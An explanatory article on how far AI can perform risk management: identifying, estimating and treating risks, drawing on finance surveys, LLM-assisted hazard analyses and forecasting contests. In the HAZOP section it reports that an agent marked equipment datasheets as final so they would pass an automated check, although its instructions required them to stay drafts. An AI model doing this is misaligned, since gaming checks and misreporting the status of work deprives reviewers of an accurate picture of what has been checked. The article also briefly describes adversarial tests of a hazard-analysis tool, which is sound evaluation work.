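# Whether AI can carry out the risk management cycle, and what changes when it acts

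## The risk management cycle and the difference between analysing and acting

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong, judging how likely and how bad it would be, deciding what to do about it, and checking whether that worked. Banks do it for loans and fraud, engineers for bridges and chemical plants, security teams for computer networks, and AI developers for the models they release. Much of the work is reading records, estimating and comparing, so organisations have used software for parts of it for decades. Newer AI systems, especially those built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language), can take on parts that older software handled badly, such as reading an incident report or drafting a list of things that might fail. Some can also act on what they find. Whether they do any of this well enough to rely on depends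 on the part of the work.

### Risk, hazard and appetite

A water pipe running through an unheated loft is a hazard in winter, meaning a condition or event that can lead to harm. Suppose the homeowner estimates that the pipe will freeze and burst in one winter out of twenty, and that a burst would do £8,000 of damage. The risk combines the chance of the unwanted event and the size of the harm if it happens. Multiplying the two gives an average loss of £400 a year. That figure is useful when she prices insulation, but it does not show whether she could find £8,000 all at once, which may matter more to her.

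She could wrap the pipe in foam, which would cut the chance of a burst to one winter in a hundred. She could also learn where the stopcock is, so that she could shut off the water early and halve the damage. Both are mitigation, which means reducing the likelihood or harm of a known risk, including by containing an event already under way. Draining the pipe before the first frost is prevention, because an empty pipe has no water to freeze. The two categories overlap slightly, since foam does prevent some bursts, but only mitigation is still possible once the pipe has burst.

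Once the foam is on and the stopcock has been found, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a £4,000 bill remains, which is the residual risk. Whether the owner can live with it depends on her risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk she has decided to accept. In an organisation, the leadership makes that decision. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, defines risk appetite for financial firms as the total level and types of risk they will take on to reach their objectives, within what they could bear. Data about pipes can't determine the owner's appetite, because it depends on her savings and how much worry she can tolerate.

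### The steps of the cycle

The best-known general description of the process is ISO 31000, a set of guidelines that the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2009 and revised in 2018. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which is broader than the sense used in the loft example because it includes good effects as well as bad ones. The narrower sense is enough for discussing harm. The steps are easy to follow in the case of a bank that worries about payment fraud.

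The bank starts by setting the context and criteria. It decides which payments and customers to cover, how much fraud loss to accept, and how many honest customers it is willing to inconvenience. In risk identification it lists the ways fraud could happen, such as stolen card details, a caller who pretends to be from the bank, or accounts that criminals open to pass stolen money along. In risk analysis it estimates how often each of these happens and what it costs. In risk evaluation it compares those estimates with its criteria and decides which risks need action. In risk treatment it chooses measures and puts them in place, such as blocking or delaying certain payments, buying insurance, dropping a product, or knowingly accepting the risk. In monitoring and review it checks whether the measures work and whether the fraudsters have changed their methods, then repeats the cycle. ISO also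 asks organisations to consult the people affected and keep records throughout. It presents the steps in order but expects people to go back and forth between them.

People who talk about AI and risk usually have four tasks in mind: identifying, quantifying, mitigating and preventing risks. In ISO's terms, the first is identification, the second is analysis, and the last two are treatment. This list leaves out setting criteria, evaluating risks against them, and monitoring. Even if a system did all four tasks very well, somebody would still have to decide how much loss is too much, and whether stopping one more theft is worth locking another ten honest people out of their accounts. Claims that a product "does risk management" tend to omit these decisions.

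### Four stages within each step

Describing what a machine does in risk management requires a finer unit than a single step of the cycle. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes one. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) summarises the model as four stages that most systems go through, each of which depends on the one before: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. These stages correspond to how a person senses, perceives, decides and responds. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a description of a system's automation should cover the degree at each stage.

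The table below crosses the stages with ISO's steps for an imaginary fraud desk. Another bank could divide the work differently.

| Step of the cycle | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context and criteria | Software collects past losses and complaints | Software totals them by product | Directors set the limits | Staff write the limits into policy |
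| Identification | Software reads payment records and fraud reports | Software groups unfamiliar patterns | An analyst decides which patterns are new risks | The analyst adds them to the bank's list |
| Analysis | Software finds similar past cases | Software estimates frequency and loss | The analyst picks the estimate to rely on | The analyst records it |
| Evaluation | Software fetches estimates and limits | Software compares them | A manager accepts the risk or orders action | The manager signs |
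| Treatment, for one payment | Software reads the payment details | Software scores the payment | Software applies a rule that staff approved | Software blocks the payment |
| Monitoring and review | Software logs outcomes | Software reports changes in fraud | A manager decides whether to change the rule | An engineer changes it |

Software is used in every row of the table, but only one row is fully automated. The claim that this bank "uses AI to evaluate risk" is true for two of the four cells.

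The columns also differ in the consequences of a mistake. An analyst can discard a poor estimate before it affects anything. Akash and colleagues point to evidence that automated gathering and analysis can help a person even when it is right only about 70% of the time, whereas the value of automated choosing and acting depends more on people trusting the system to the right degree.

### The same payment, flagged or blocked

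The left side of the table describes an analytic system, and the right side describes an agent. An analytic system produces findings, estimates or advice but changes nothing itself. An agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that change things outside it.

Suppose a payment of £4,900 is about to leave a retired customer's account at two in the morning for an account opened last week. An analytic system compares the payment with the customer's history, gives it a high fraud score and puts it in a queue with the reasons attached. An analyst reads the entry, perhaps phones the customer, and decides whether to stop the payment.

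An agent with the goal of stopping fraud begins in the same way, then looks up the receiving account, finds two similar payments waiting to go out, blocks all three, freezes the customer's account, sends her a text message and opens a case file. Nobody scripted that sequence. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes how such a system breaks a goal into smaller tasks, selects and calls tools such as databases, looks at the intermediate results and revises its approach. Older software that declines a card payment whenever a fixed rule applies also acts, but unlike an agent, it takes a single step and does no planning.

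The distinction matters even if both systems contain the same fraud model. In an invented example, the bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. The model catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one honest payment in every thousand, or about 1,000 a day. Only about 8% of the roughly 1,090 payments it flags are fraudulent. In the analytic system, the errors take up staff time, and if an analyst clears 50 alerts a day, the bank needs 22 analysts. With the agent, the errors leave up to a thousand customers a day unable to get at their money, some of them with rent due. The agent's advantage is speed, because an alert does nothing until somebody reads it, and by then the £4,900 may be gone.

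Many arrangements fall between these two. One is the approval point, where an agent must wait for a person's consent before continuing. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank that built what it calls an agentic system on top of AI that already monitored more than 80 million signals a day. The system continuously looks for new fraud patterns and writes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect. According to the Financial Stability Board, the system has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period of 2025. The account includes no comparison group, and fraud losses also change for other reasons, so it is hard to know how much of the fall the system caused.

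Although this system is labelled an agent, it does not carry out the last stage. It gathers and analyses information, does part of the choosing by proposing a rule, and then waits for the analysts. By the definitions above, it is closer to an analytic system than to the agent that froze the account. Calling a machine an "agent" on a product or in a survey answer does not establish which stages it has taken over.

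### How far financial firms use agents

That looseness goes a long way towards explaining the adoption figures, which look contradictory at first.

The most recent figures cover the United Kingdom. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports the fourth survey run jointly by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of financial firms. The numbers here come from a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024. 80% said they were already deploying agents, and a further 14% planned to within a year. But most of the deployed agents recommend actions while people decide and execute, and only 2% of respondents reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents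 to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

Four in five firms have something they call an agent, and about one in fifty lets it act autonomously. Many of the others are running analytic systems under the definitions above. Participation was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) noted while the survey was open, so firms interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The ten biggest users among the respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, so the percentage of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much work it does.

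The share is lower internationally. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, of which 203 were fintechs (young, digital-first companies) and 149 were traditional institutions. It found that 52% were at least piloting agentic AI (29% were at the pilot stage and 23% were further along). The share was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions. The sample leans towards smaller firms, the answers are self-assessments, and participation was also voluntary.

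The figure is lower still in Hong Kong, where 13% of financial institutions had implemented agentic AI and another 56% planned to. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) reports these findings from a study by the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research, based on a survey and interviews between January and July 2026.

Some of the spread from 13% to 80% must come from differences in place and timing, and some from the wording of the questions, since "implemented", "piloting" and "deploying" describe different levels of adoption. The 2% figure is the most relevant to delegated action because it is the only one that measures how much the AI is allowed to do.

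Buyers' caution seems to explain that low figure better than a shortage of products does. The Cambridge survey also asked 143 companies that sell AI to the financial sector about the most autonomous product they offer. For 21%, that product recommends and a person decides; for 29%, it acts once a person approves; for 26%, it acts while a person can intervene; and for 24%, it is fully autonomous. Half the vendors therefore offer more autonomy than nearly all the UK firms say they have granted. The gap is very wide, although the comparison is rough because the two samples differ.

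### What counts as performing a step

Without a standard, any impressive demonstration would pass as proof that AI can perform a step of the cycle. A reasonable standard is that the system performs the step at least as well as the people or software now doing it, on a measure stated beforehand, and that people discover its failures in time to act on them. The system doesn't have to be perfect, since fraud analysts and loan officers also make mistakes.

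The comparison is the part most often missing from success stories. The Financial Stability Board reports that a regional bank's models identified over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022, at least three months before the borrowers ran into difficulty, and that over 80% of the borrowers identified as at risk then avoided default. The system may well be excellent, but the account doesn't say how many healthy borrowers the models also flagged. That number matters because a system that flagged every borrower would have caught all the bad loans. Some of the borrowers who avoided default would presumably have kept paying without help. The account also doesn't report what the bank's loan officers would have spotted unaided. One of the Board's illustrative examples describes a fairer test, in which a firm compares a new fraud model with the older one it would replace and counts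 both the frauds missed and the honest payments wrongly stopped.

Performance is hard to measure for some steps. A bank can score its fraud predictions because it usually learns of fraud when the victim complains. But a summary of a long prospectus has no single right answer to compare it with, so another firm in the Board's examples has staff check every summary before anyone else uses it.

The step also affects how quickly a failure surfaces. The customer with the frozen account will ring the bank that morning, and the bank can unfreeze it. A badly estimated default rate might take a year or more to show. Omissions are the hardest to notice, because if a system leaves a hazard off a list, nothing on the list shows that it is missing, and the organisation may find out only when the event happens.

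## Identifying risks

Because omissions are hard to notice, safety engineers try not to rely on whatever hazards come to mind. They follow search procedures, going through a system part by part and asking the same questions about each part. The work is long and repetitive, and most of it is writing, so it is an obvious task to give a language model.

### How a structured search works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is one of these procedures. It looks for accidents caused by component failures and for those caused by unsafe interactions between components that all work as designed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method's four steps and applies them to an aircraft's wheel brakes, an example from the STPA handbook.

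Engineers first name the losses they want to avoid, such as injury to people or damage to the aircraft. They also list the hazards, which in STPA are system states that lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. One example of a hazard is an aircraft that has left the runway.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands sent between people and parts of the system, and the information that comes back. The pilots switch on the automatic brake, its controller sends commands to the brakes, and sensors report the wheel speed to the controller.

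In the third step they check whether each command could cause a hazard in four cases: the controller doesn't give it; the controller gives it; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it lasts too long or stops too soon. Each case that could cause a hazard is an unsafe control action. For example, the brake controller might fail to brake in an emergency landing, brake while the aircraft is accelerating for take-off, brake too late after the pilots abandon a take-off, or release the brakes too early on landing.

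Finally, the engineers write loss scenarios, which explain how the problem could happen. For instance, the controller might fail to brake because a faulty sensor signals that the aircraft is still in the air.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, because the method distinguishes four kinds of each. They therefore leave the first two steps to engineers and have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, draft the last two. An engineer then deletes the wrong entries and adds others.

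*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which the model also proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary code then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and question, and the model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. This stops the model from skipping combinations, as a tired engineer might late in a long table. But it doesn't help if a controller is missing from the control structure. If mechanics at one airport routinely switch off the automatic brake during towing and sometimes forget to switch it back on, there are no slots for the mechanics unless somebody who knows about the habit adds them to the control structure.

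### How much of the output is right

In the brake example, Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 unsafe control actions. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of them correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 wrong. Of 50 loss scenarios, they judged 49 correct and useful and none wrong.

The second result is hard to accept as reported. The exercise was about aircraft brakes, but the list of hazards in the prompt included some from the handbook's other examples, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those. One described a communication fault that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The markers still accepted all 22. The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen the worked example in training, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge.

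Other studies are less favourable. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied STPA with ChatGPT to a car's emergency brake and to a system that manages electricity demand. It concluded that ChatGPT alone may be too unreliable, although a carefully designed collaboration with it might outperform human experts. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini unaided and found weaknesses in both analyses. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced.

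The chemical industry's usual method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides a plant into sections, called nodes, and applies words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the flow, pressure or temperature in each one to produce deviations to consider. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested four models. According to Siddique's summary, between 19% and 37% of the scenarios the models wrote were valid.

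In a more recent case, *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), an agent wrote a HAZOP for an ammonia plant. The HAZOP covered 16 nodes, 67 deviations and 72 scenarios, and listed 59 safeguards and 46 follow-up actions. Every entry is marked "proposed" because no HAZOP team has met to consider it. That label is accurate, but status labels still need checking. In the same project, a reviewer found equipment datasheets marked as final so that they would pass an automated check, although the agent's instructions required them to stay drafts until somebody had checked them.

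*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) provides the largest comparison with experts. It uses 3,000 hazard analyses that certified engineers wrote for car projects, all about one malfunction in which the car produces unrequested drive force. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, received a driving situation and had to describe the hazardous event, the resulting harm and the people at risk. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 against the engineers' versions. On a sample of 180 answers, its scores closely tracked those of certified engineers.

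With a few worked examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for describing the chain of events leading to the accident was 0.20. Wu and colleagues write that the models generally do well at describing hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with that score. The models tended to leave out bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic. In one example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and gave no distance. The situation as printed doesn't mention a slope, so the engineers may have had information that the model wasn't given. If that happened often, the low score is partly due to missing information, which a better model wouldn't fix.

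Most of these studies count how much of a model's output is useful, but few count how many of the experts' hazards the model found. A model could write 39 useful entries out of 50 and still miss half of what a good team would have listed. Researchers can also ask what a model adds to a list that experts have already made, which is the more useful question for a hospital that has one. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Failure mode and effects analysis is a method for working out how each part of a process could fail and what would follow. In the study, physicists, quality engineers and software developers used four models to look for new failure modes in a system that plans radiotherapy.

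### Analysing the analysis tool

A tool that drafts hazard analyses can itself contribute to an accident, for example by inventing a safety standard that an engineer then relies on. Tetteh and colleagues therefore applied STPA to their own tool. The controllers include the language model, the code that checks its output, the gate that controls whether a report may leave the tool, and the engineer on call. The team examined the commands these controllers give and found hazards that would never come up in a study of brakes. The tool might send out a report that still contained errors, or switch to another version of the model without recording the change. Someone might tamper with the description of a system to steer the analysis.

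The team used these hazards to derive eight rules for the tool's machinery, such as logging every call to the model, and 21 rules for the analysis, such as checking that a standard exists before citing it. To test the 21 rules, they wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour and scored the responses from 0 to 2. Adding the rules to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

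The tool's analysis of itself is harder to interpret. Tetteh and colleagues gave the tool its own description and used a keyword search to check which of the eight machinery rules appeared in the analysis. All eight appeared when the tool ran on a pair of stronger models, and three appeared with a weaker pair. The stronger pair also produced all eight for a separate tool that reviews program code, while analyses of brakes and other hardware contained almost none. But when the team removed all the rules from the prompt, the weaker pair's count rose from three to six. Expanding the description from 66 words to 490, without adding components, raised the count from four to eight. The count therefore depends on the amount of text searched. No safety engineers have independently scored the analyses.

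For somebody buying such a tool, the choice of model can greatly change how many risks it lists. In a comparison on three hardware systems, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183 with identical instructions. Some of the extra entries may be padding, but a manager who sees only the list of 45 has no reason to suspect that another model would have listed four times as many.

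### Software flaws, where claims can be tested

Computer security is a better test of how well AI can find risks, because a reported vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) is often easy to check. A tester can run the program on the suspicious input and see whether it crashes or leaks data.

The security researcher Sean Heelan described such a test in May 2025. He gave OpenAI's o3 model part of the Linux operating system that contained a flaw he already knew about. In 100 runs, the model found the flaw 8 times and made 28 false reports. When he gave it a larger body of code, it found the known flaw only once, but one of its other reports described a serious flaw that nobody had noticed before.

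The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, also measured how many flaws AI systems missed. The organisers planted 70 flaws in widely used software. The finalists' systems together found 54 of them, plus 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They also repaired many automatically, which is mitigation. Because the organisers had a complete list of the planted flaws, they could calculate that the systems combined had missed 23% of them. Safety engineers almost never have such a list. Natural flaws may be harder or easier to find than planted ones.

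By early 2026, models were finding serious flaws in heavily examined software. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser during a two-week project with Mozilla, which rated 14 of them high severity. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports in total, and many of the others described ordinary bugs.

AI-generated vulnerability reports can waste the time of the people who receive them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote that more than 15% of the security reports it received used to describe real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, and he attributed much of the drop to reports that people had generated with AI and not checked. The maintainers went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than twenty, and the project stopped paying rewards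 for reports at the end of January 2026. But they were willing to use AI output when enough of it was correct to be worth reading. In autumn 2025 they fixed around 50 bugs after the researcher Joshua Rogers sent them findings from AI-assisted tools.

A factory manager with 72 proposed hazards is in a worse position than Stenberg, because nobody can test a hazard by trying to trigger it in the factory. An expert has to rule out each false entry by judgement, and may be wrong.

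### Estimating what is still missing

Checking each entry in a list of risks, even perfectly, would not show whether the list was complete. A completed STPA table shows only that somebody has considered every combination in the diagram. Siddique argues that nobody can verify before a system goes into use that an analysis has found every failure that could cause harm. Accidents later reveal some of the gaps, but companies tend not to share their accident records.

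A team can roughly estimate how many hazards it has missed by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release a first catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. The method works for hazards if two searchers look separately.

Suppose a team of engineers finds 40 hazards and an AI system finds 60, with 30 on both lists. Between them they have found 70 different hazards. The AI system found 30 of the engineers' 40, or three quarters. If it also found three quarters of all the hazards that exist, then its 60 are three quarters of 80. The general formula multiplies the two totals and divides by the overlap:

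40 × 60 / 30 = 80

About 80 hazards exist on this estimate, so about 10 are still missing from both lists.

False entries and missed matches can both distort the estimate. If 15 of the AI system's 60 entries are wrong, and all of them are outside the overlap, only 45 are real and the estimate falls from 80 to 60. Matches can be missed because people and models describe the same hazard in different words. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool compared labels and reported complete disagreement between models that had used different names for the same hazards. Its replacement compares words, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a comparison by meaning. If the team in the example recognised only 15 of the 30 shared hazards as matches, the estimate would double to 160.

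Careful people can correct both errors, but it is harder to satisfy the assumption that the two searches are independent. Suppose the engineers and the AI system worked from the same drawings, and 30 further hazards come from how the night shift actually runs the plant, which the drawings don't show. There are now 110 hazards, and 40 of them are on neither list. But the lists still contain 40 and 60 entries, with 30 in common, so the formula still gives a total of 80.

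Shared blind spots lower the estimate even when they are only partial. If the same hazards are hard for both searchers to find, both lists will contain mostly the easy ones and overlap more than they would by chance. Because the estimate is calculated by dividing by the overlap, a larger overlap gives a smaller total. Two searchers with opposite specialities would overlap less, which would raise the estimate. A model that learned engineering from the same manuals and accident reports as the engineers seems more likely to share their gaps, so it is safer to treat 80 as a minimum.

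Using several AI models may help less than it appears to. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares how models and experts appraised research papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to identify the same limitations in a paper as each other, whereas the experts identified different, complementary ones. Finding hazards in a plant is a different task, but if the pattern carries over, agreement among three models is weak evidence that nothing is missing. For the same reason, a capture-recapture estimate based on two models would understate how many hazards were missed.

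### Who should search, and who should stop

Usually, the AI system writes a draft and an engineer reviews it. Siddique thinks this is the worst way to divide the work, because reviewers spend most of their time checking the hazards already listed and little of it looking for missing ones. In his mathematical model, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and an AI system finds 65%. When the engineer starts from the AI draft, under time pressure, they find fewer than 9% of the hazards it missed, and the pair finds 68% in total. When the engineer searches first and the AI system then looks for gaps, the pair finds 90%.

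Siddique chose these values to be plausible, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The ranking depends on them. The usual arrangement would work well if the AI system were strong enough or the reviewer were less swayed by the draft. A second reason to let people search first, which holds whatever the values, is that capture-recapture needs two separate lists. Once an engineer has read the AI draft, the overlap between the lists mostly reflects what the engineer saw in the draft.

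The engineers should make their own list before they open the AI system's. They should also draw the control structure, or at least correct it, because errors in it carry through to every later step. They should talk to the people who operate the equipment, who know about the towing habit and the night shift. The AI system can then go through the hundreds of combinations that the engineers have no time for and propose additions. Tetteh and colleagues reach a similar division, in which the model provides breadth and the engineer provides judgement. Somebody has to plan for the work of sorting the additions, and if only one in five turns out to be real, as in the poorest HAZOP result, the exercise may not be worth repeating.

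Deciding when to stop searching for hazards takes more than an estimate of how many are missing. One unknown way to kill a passenger matters more than ten unknown ways to scratch the paint, and another week of searching costs money. The decision belongs to a person who answers for the result and has the authority to send the team back to the plant. An AI system will produce another fifty entries whenever somebody asks, so the length of its list doesn't show whether the search is finished.

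## Estimating how likely and how severe a risk is

Deciding which hazards on a list of 70 deserve money requires estimating how often each one would happen and how much harm it would do. AI systems can produce these estimates in seconds. How far to trust the estimates depends largely on how much past experience is available to check them against.

### From an average loss to a range of losses

The expected loss from a risk is its frequency multiplied by its severity. If a small manufacturer expects ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) to get through once every ten years and to cost £300,000 on average, its expected loss is £30,000 a year.

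The firm won't lose exactly £30,000 in any one year, though. Suppose nine attacks in ten cost £100,000, and the tenth also destroys the backups and costs £2.1 million. Each year the firm then has a 90% chance of losing nothing, a 9% chance of losing £100,000 and a 1% chance of losing £2.1 million. These outcomes and their probabilities make up the loss distribution. The 1% outcome accounts for £21,000 of the £30,000 expected loss. Wearing out £30,000 of cutting tools every year has the same expected loss but wouldn't bankrupt the firm.

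The inputs are uncertain too, so analysts often give each one a range instead of a single value. A computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times to build the distribution of losses. This is called Monte Carlo simulation. A language model can write the program in a minute or two, but choosing the ranges is much harder.

### Calibration and the Brier score

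If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been good, but only a long run of forecasts can show whether it was. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance should happen.

Useful forecasts distinguish higher risks from lower ones, as well as being calibrated. Suppose a company has ten suppliers, and two of them suffer a data breach during the year. Anna gave every supplier a 20% chance of a breach. Ben gave four suppliers a 50% chance, including the two that were breached, and the other six 0%. Both are perfectly calibrated on these ten cases, but Ben's forecasts are more useful because they let the company focus on four suppliers instead of ten.

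The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Anna: (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16

Ben: (4 × 0.5² + 6 × 0²) / 10 = 0.10

Suppose Carl picks out the same four suppliers as Ben but gives each of them 90%. His score is 0.164, slightly worse than that of Anna, who couldn't tell the suppliers apart, because his overconfidence outweighs what he gained by picking out those four.

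### Frequent losses with plentiful records

Card fraud and consumer credit are the easiest risks to estimate, because a bank sees thousands of outcomes and each one is small. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2017), in *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk*, argue that this kind of work suits AI because the data are abundant, the objectives are clear, and a bank can mostly control its risks one position at a time. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, apply the same reasoning to the day-to-day supervision of banks, including fraud supervision. They add that the rules seldom change while a decision is being made and that mistakes do little harm.

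This argument is about conditions, and neither paper measures how well a fraud or credit model performs. Other studies compare machine learning directly with older methods. *A systematic review of early warning systems in finance* (2023) reports that, in a 2004 study of Taiwan's commercial banks, a support vector machine (an early machine-learning method for sorting cases into groups) predicted financial distress more accurately than conventional statistical models.

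Consumer lenders have traditionally used logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a borrower and converts the total into a probability of default. Newer models combine hundreds of decision trees and can pick up interactions between these facts, for example that a large card balance matters more when the borrower has just changed jobs. They have generally predicted default somewhat better than logistic regression, often by a small margin. These specialised models learn from a lender's own records, so their success is little evidence of how well a chatbot would predict whether a borrower will repay.

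A bank can test whether a new model works better than its old one for its own customers by running both on loans made after the training data ends. It should check calibration separately from ranking, because a new model could be better at sorting borrowers from safest to riskiest but predict that 2% will default when 3% do. On 100,000 loans of £5,000 each, with nothing recovered from defaults, the bank would underestimate its losses by £5 million.

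Even a well-tested model can become inaccurate when people react to it. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. If a bank blocks large payments made at night, fraudsters will try small ones during the day. With fraud, at least, victims' complaints soon reveal the change.

### One-off questions

There is no bank of records for questions such as whether a regulator will ban a solvent next year or whether a strike will close a port. To answer them, skilled forecasters start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust for what is different this time. General-purpose language models can now do much the same.

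Until mid-2025, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. A negative score means the AI team did worse. It scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, and chance could plausibly explain its deficit in only one of the four quarters. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

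AI did much better in the following months. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had likely tied with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. ForecastBench is the institute's continuously updated set of questions. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup is a less strict test than the contests with the professional team. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-heads. It was written before the September win, by a forecaster who works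 with one of the AI companies.

The entry from a company called Cassi AI tied on ForecastBench, where the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest gap in either direction.

A more serious problem is that the people and the machines answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the point is correct. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty to compare forecasters across different questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that developers enter new systems every two weeks, so one of them might eventually pass the human mark by luck.

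The adjustment can affect scores as much as forecasting skill does. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench's two types of question as "market" questions, taken from prediction markets, and "dataset" questions, generated from databases of things like share prices. Scores run from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions in April 2026 and the best AI system scored 75.8, which correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. But *The copier line* (2026), which uses data from August, gives the superforecasters' published market score as 75.6. Nobody had collected new human forecasts in between, so the 4.7-point drop, which is larger than the April gap between people and machines, presumably came from changes in the scoring or in the set of questions with known answers.

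*The copier line* also notes that the overall score is a plain average of the scores on the two question types, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round of human forecasts in autumn 2026, which should give a cleaner comparison.

Good forecasts have become much cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks per problem. Telling the Future estimates that an AI system can do a week of a person's research in half an hour, and mentions one that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. It lists overconfidence, occasional mistakes with probability and missed connections among the systems' weaknesses. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports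 that companies already buy AI forecasts to monitor risks, and that one supplier has worked for the British government.

Much of risk management, however, depends on conditional questions, such as how much the chance of a flood would fall if a factory manager bought a second pump. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Forecasters must also tell cause from association. Firms with more security staff may suffer more attacks because they have more worth stealing, and a forecaster who relied on that pattern would wrongly conclude that cutting security staff reduces attacks.

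### Two studies without an answer key

Tournaments work because the answers eventually arrive. Many risk assessments never get a clear answer, so researchers compare the AI system with experts instead.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked five models and 50 people to assess an imaginary technology company as a business partner. The company had answered 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, a list of security practices published by the Center for Internet Security. Most of its answers were reassuring, but a few showed gaps, such as a software inventory that covered only about 85% of its programs. The raters scored each answer from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk).

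The models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the people's averaged 3.60. The two sets of ratings largely rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect straight-line match). The models therefore put the answers in a similar order of concern, but gave lower numbers. If the buyer set a threshold and followed up every answer with an average rating above 3, the people's ratings would lead to 15 follow-ups and the models' to three.

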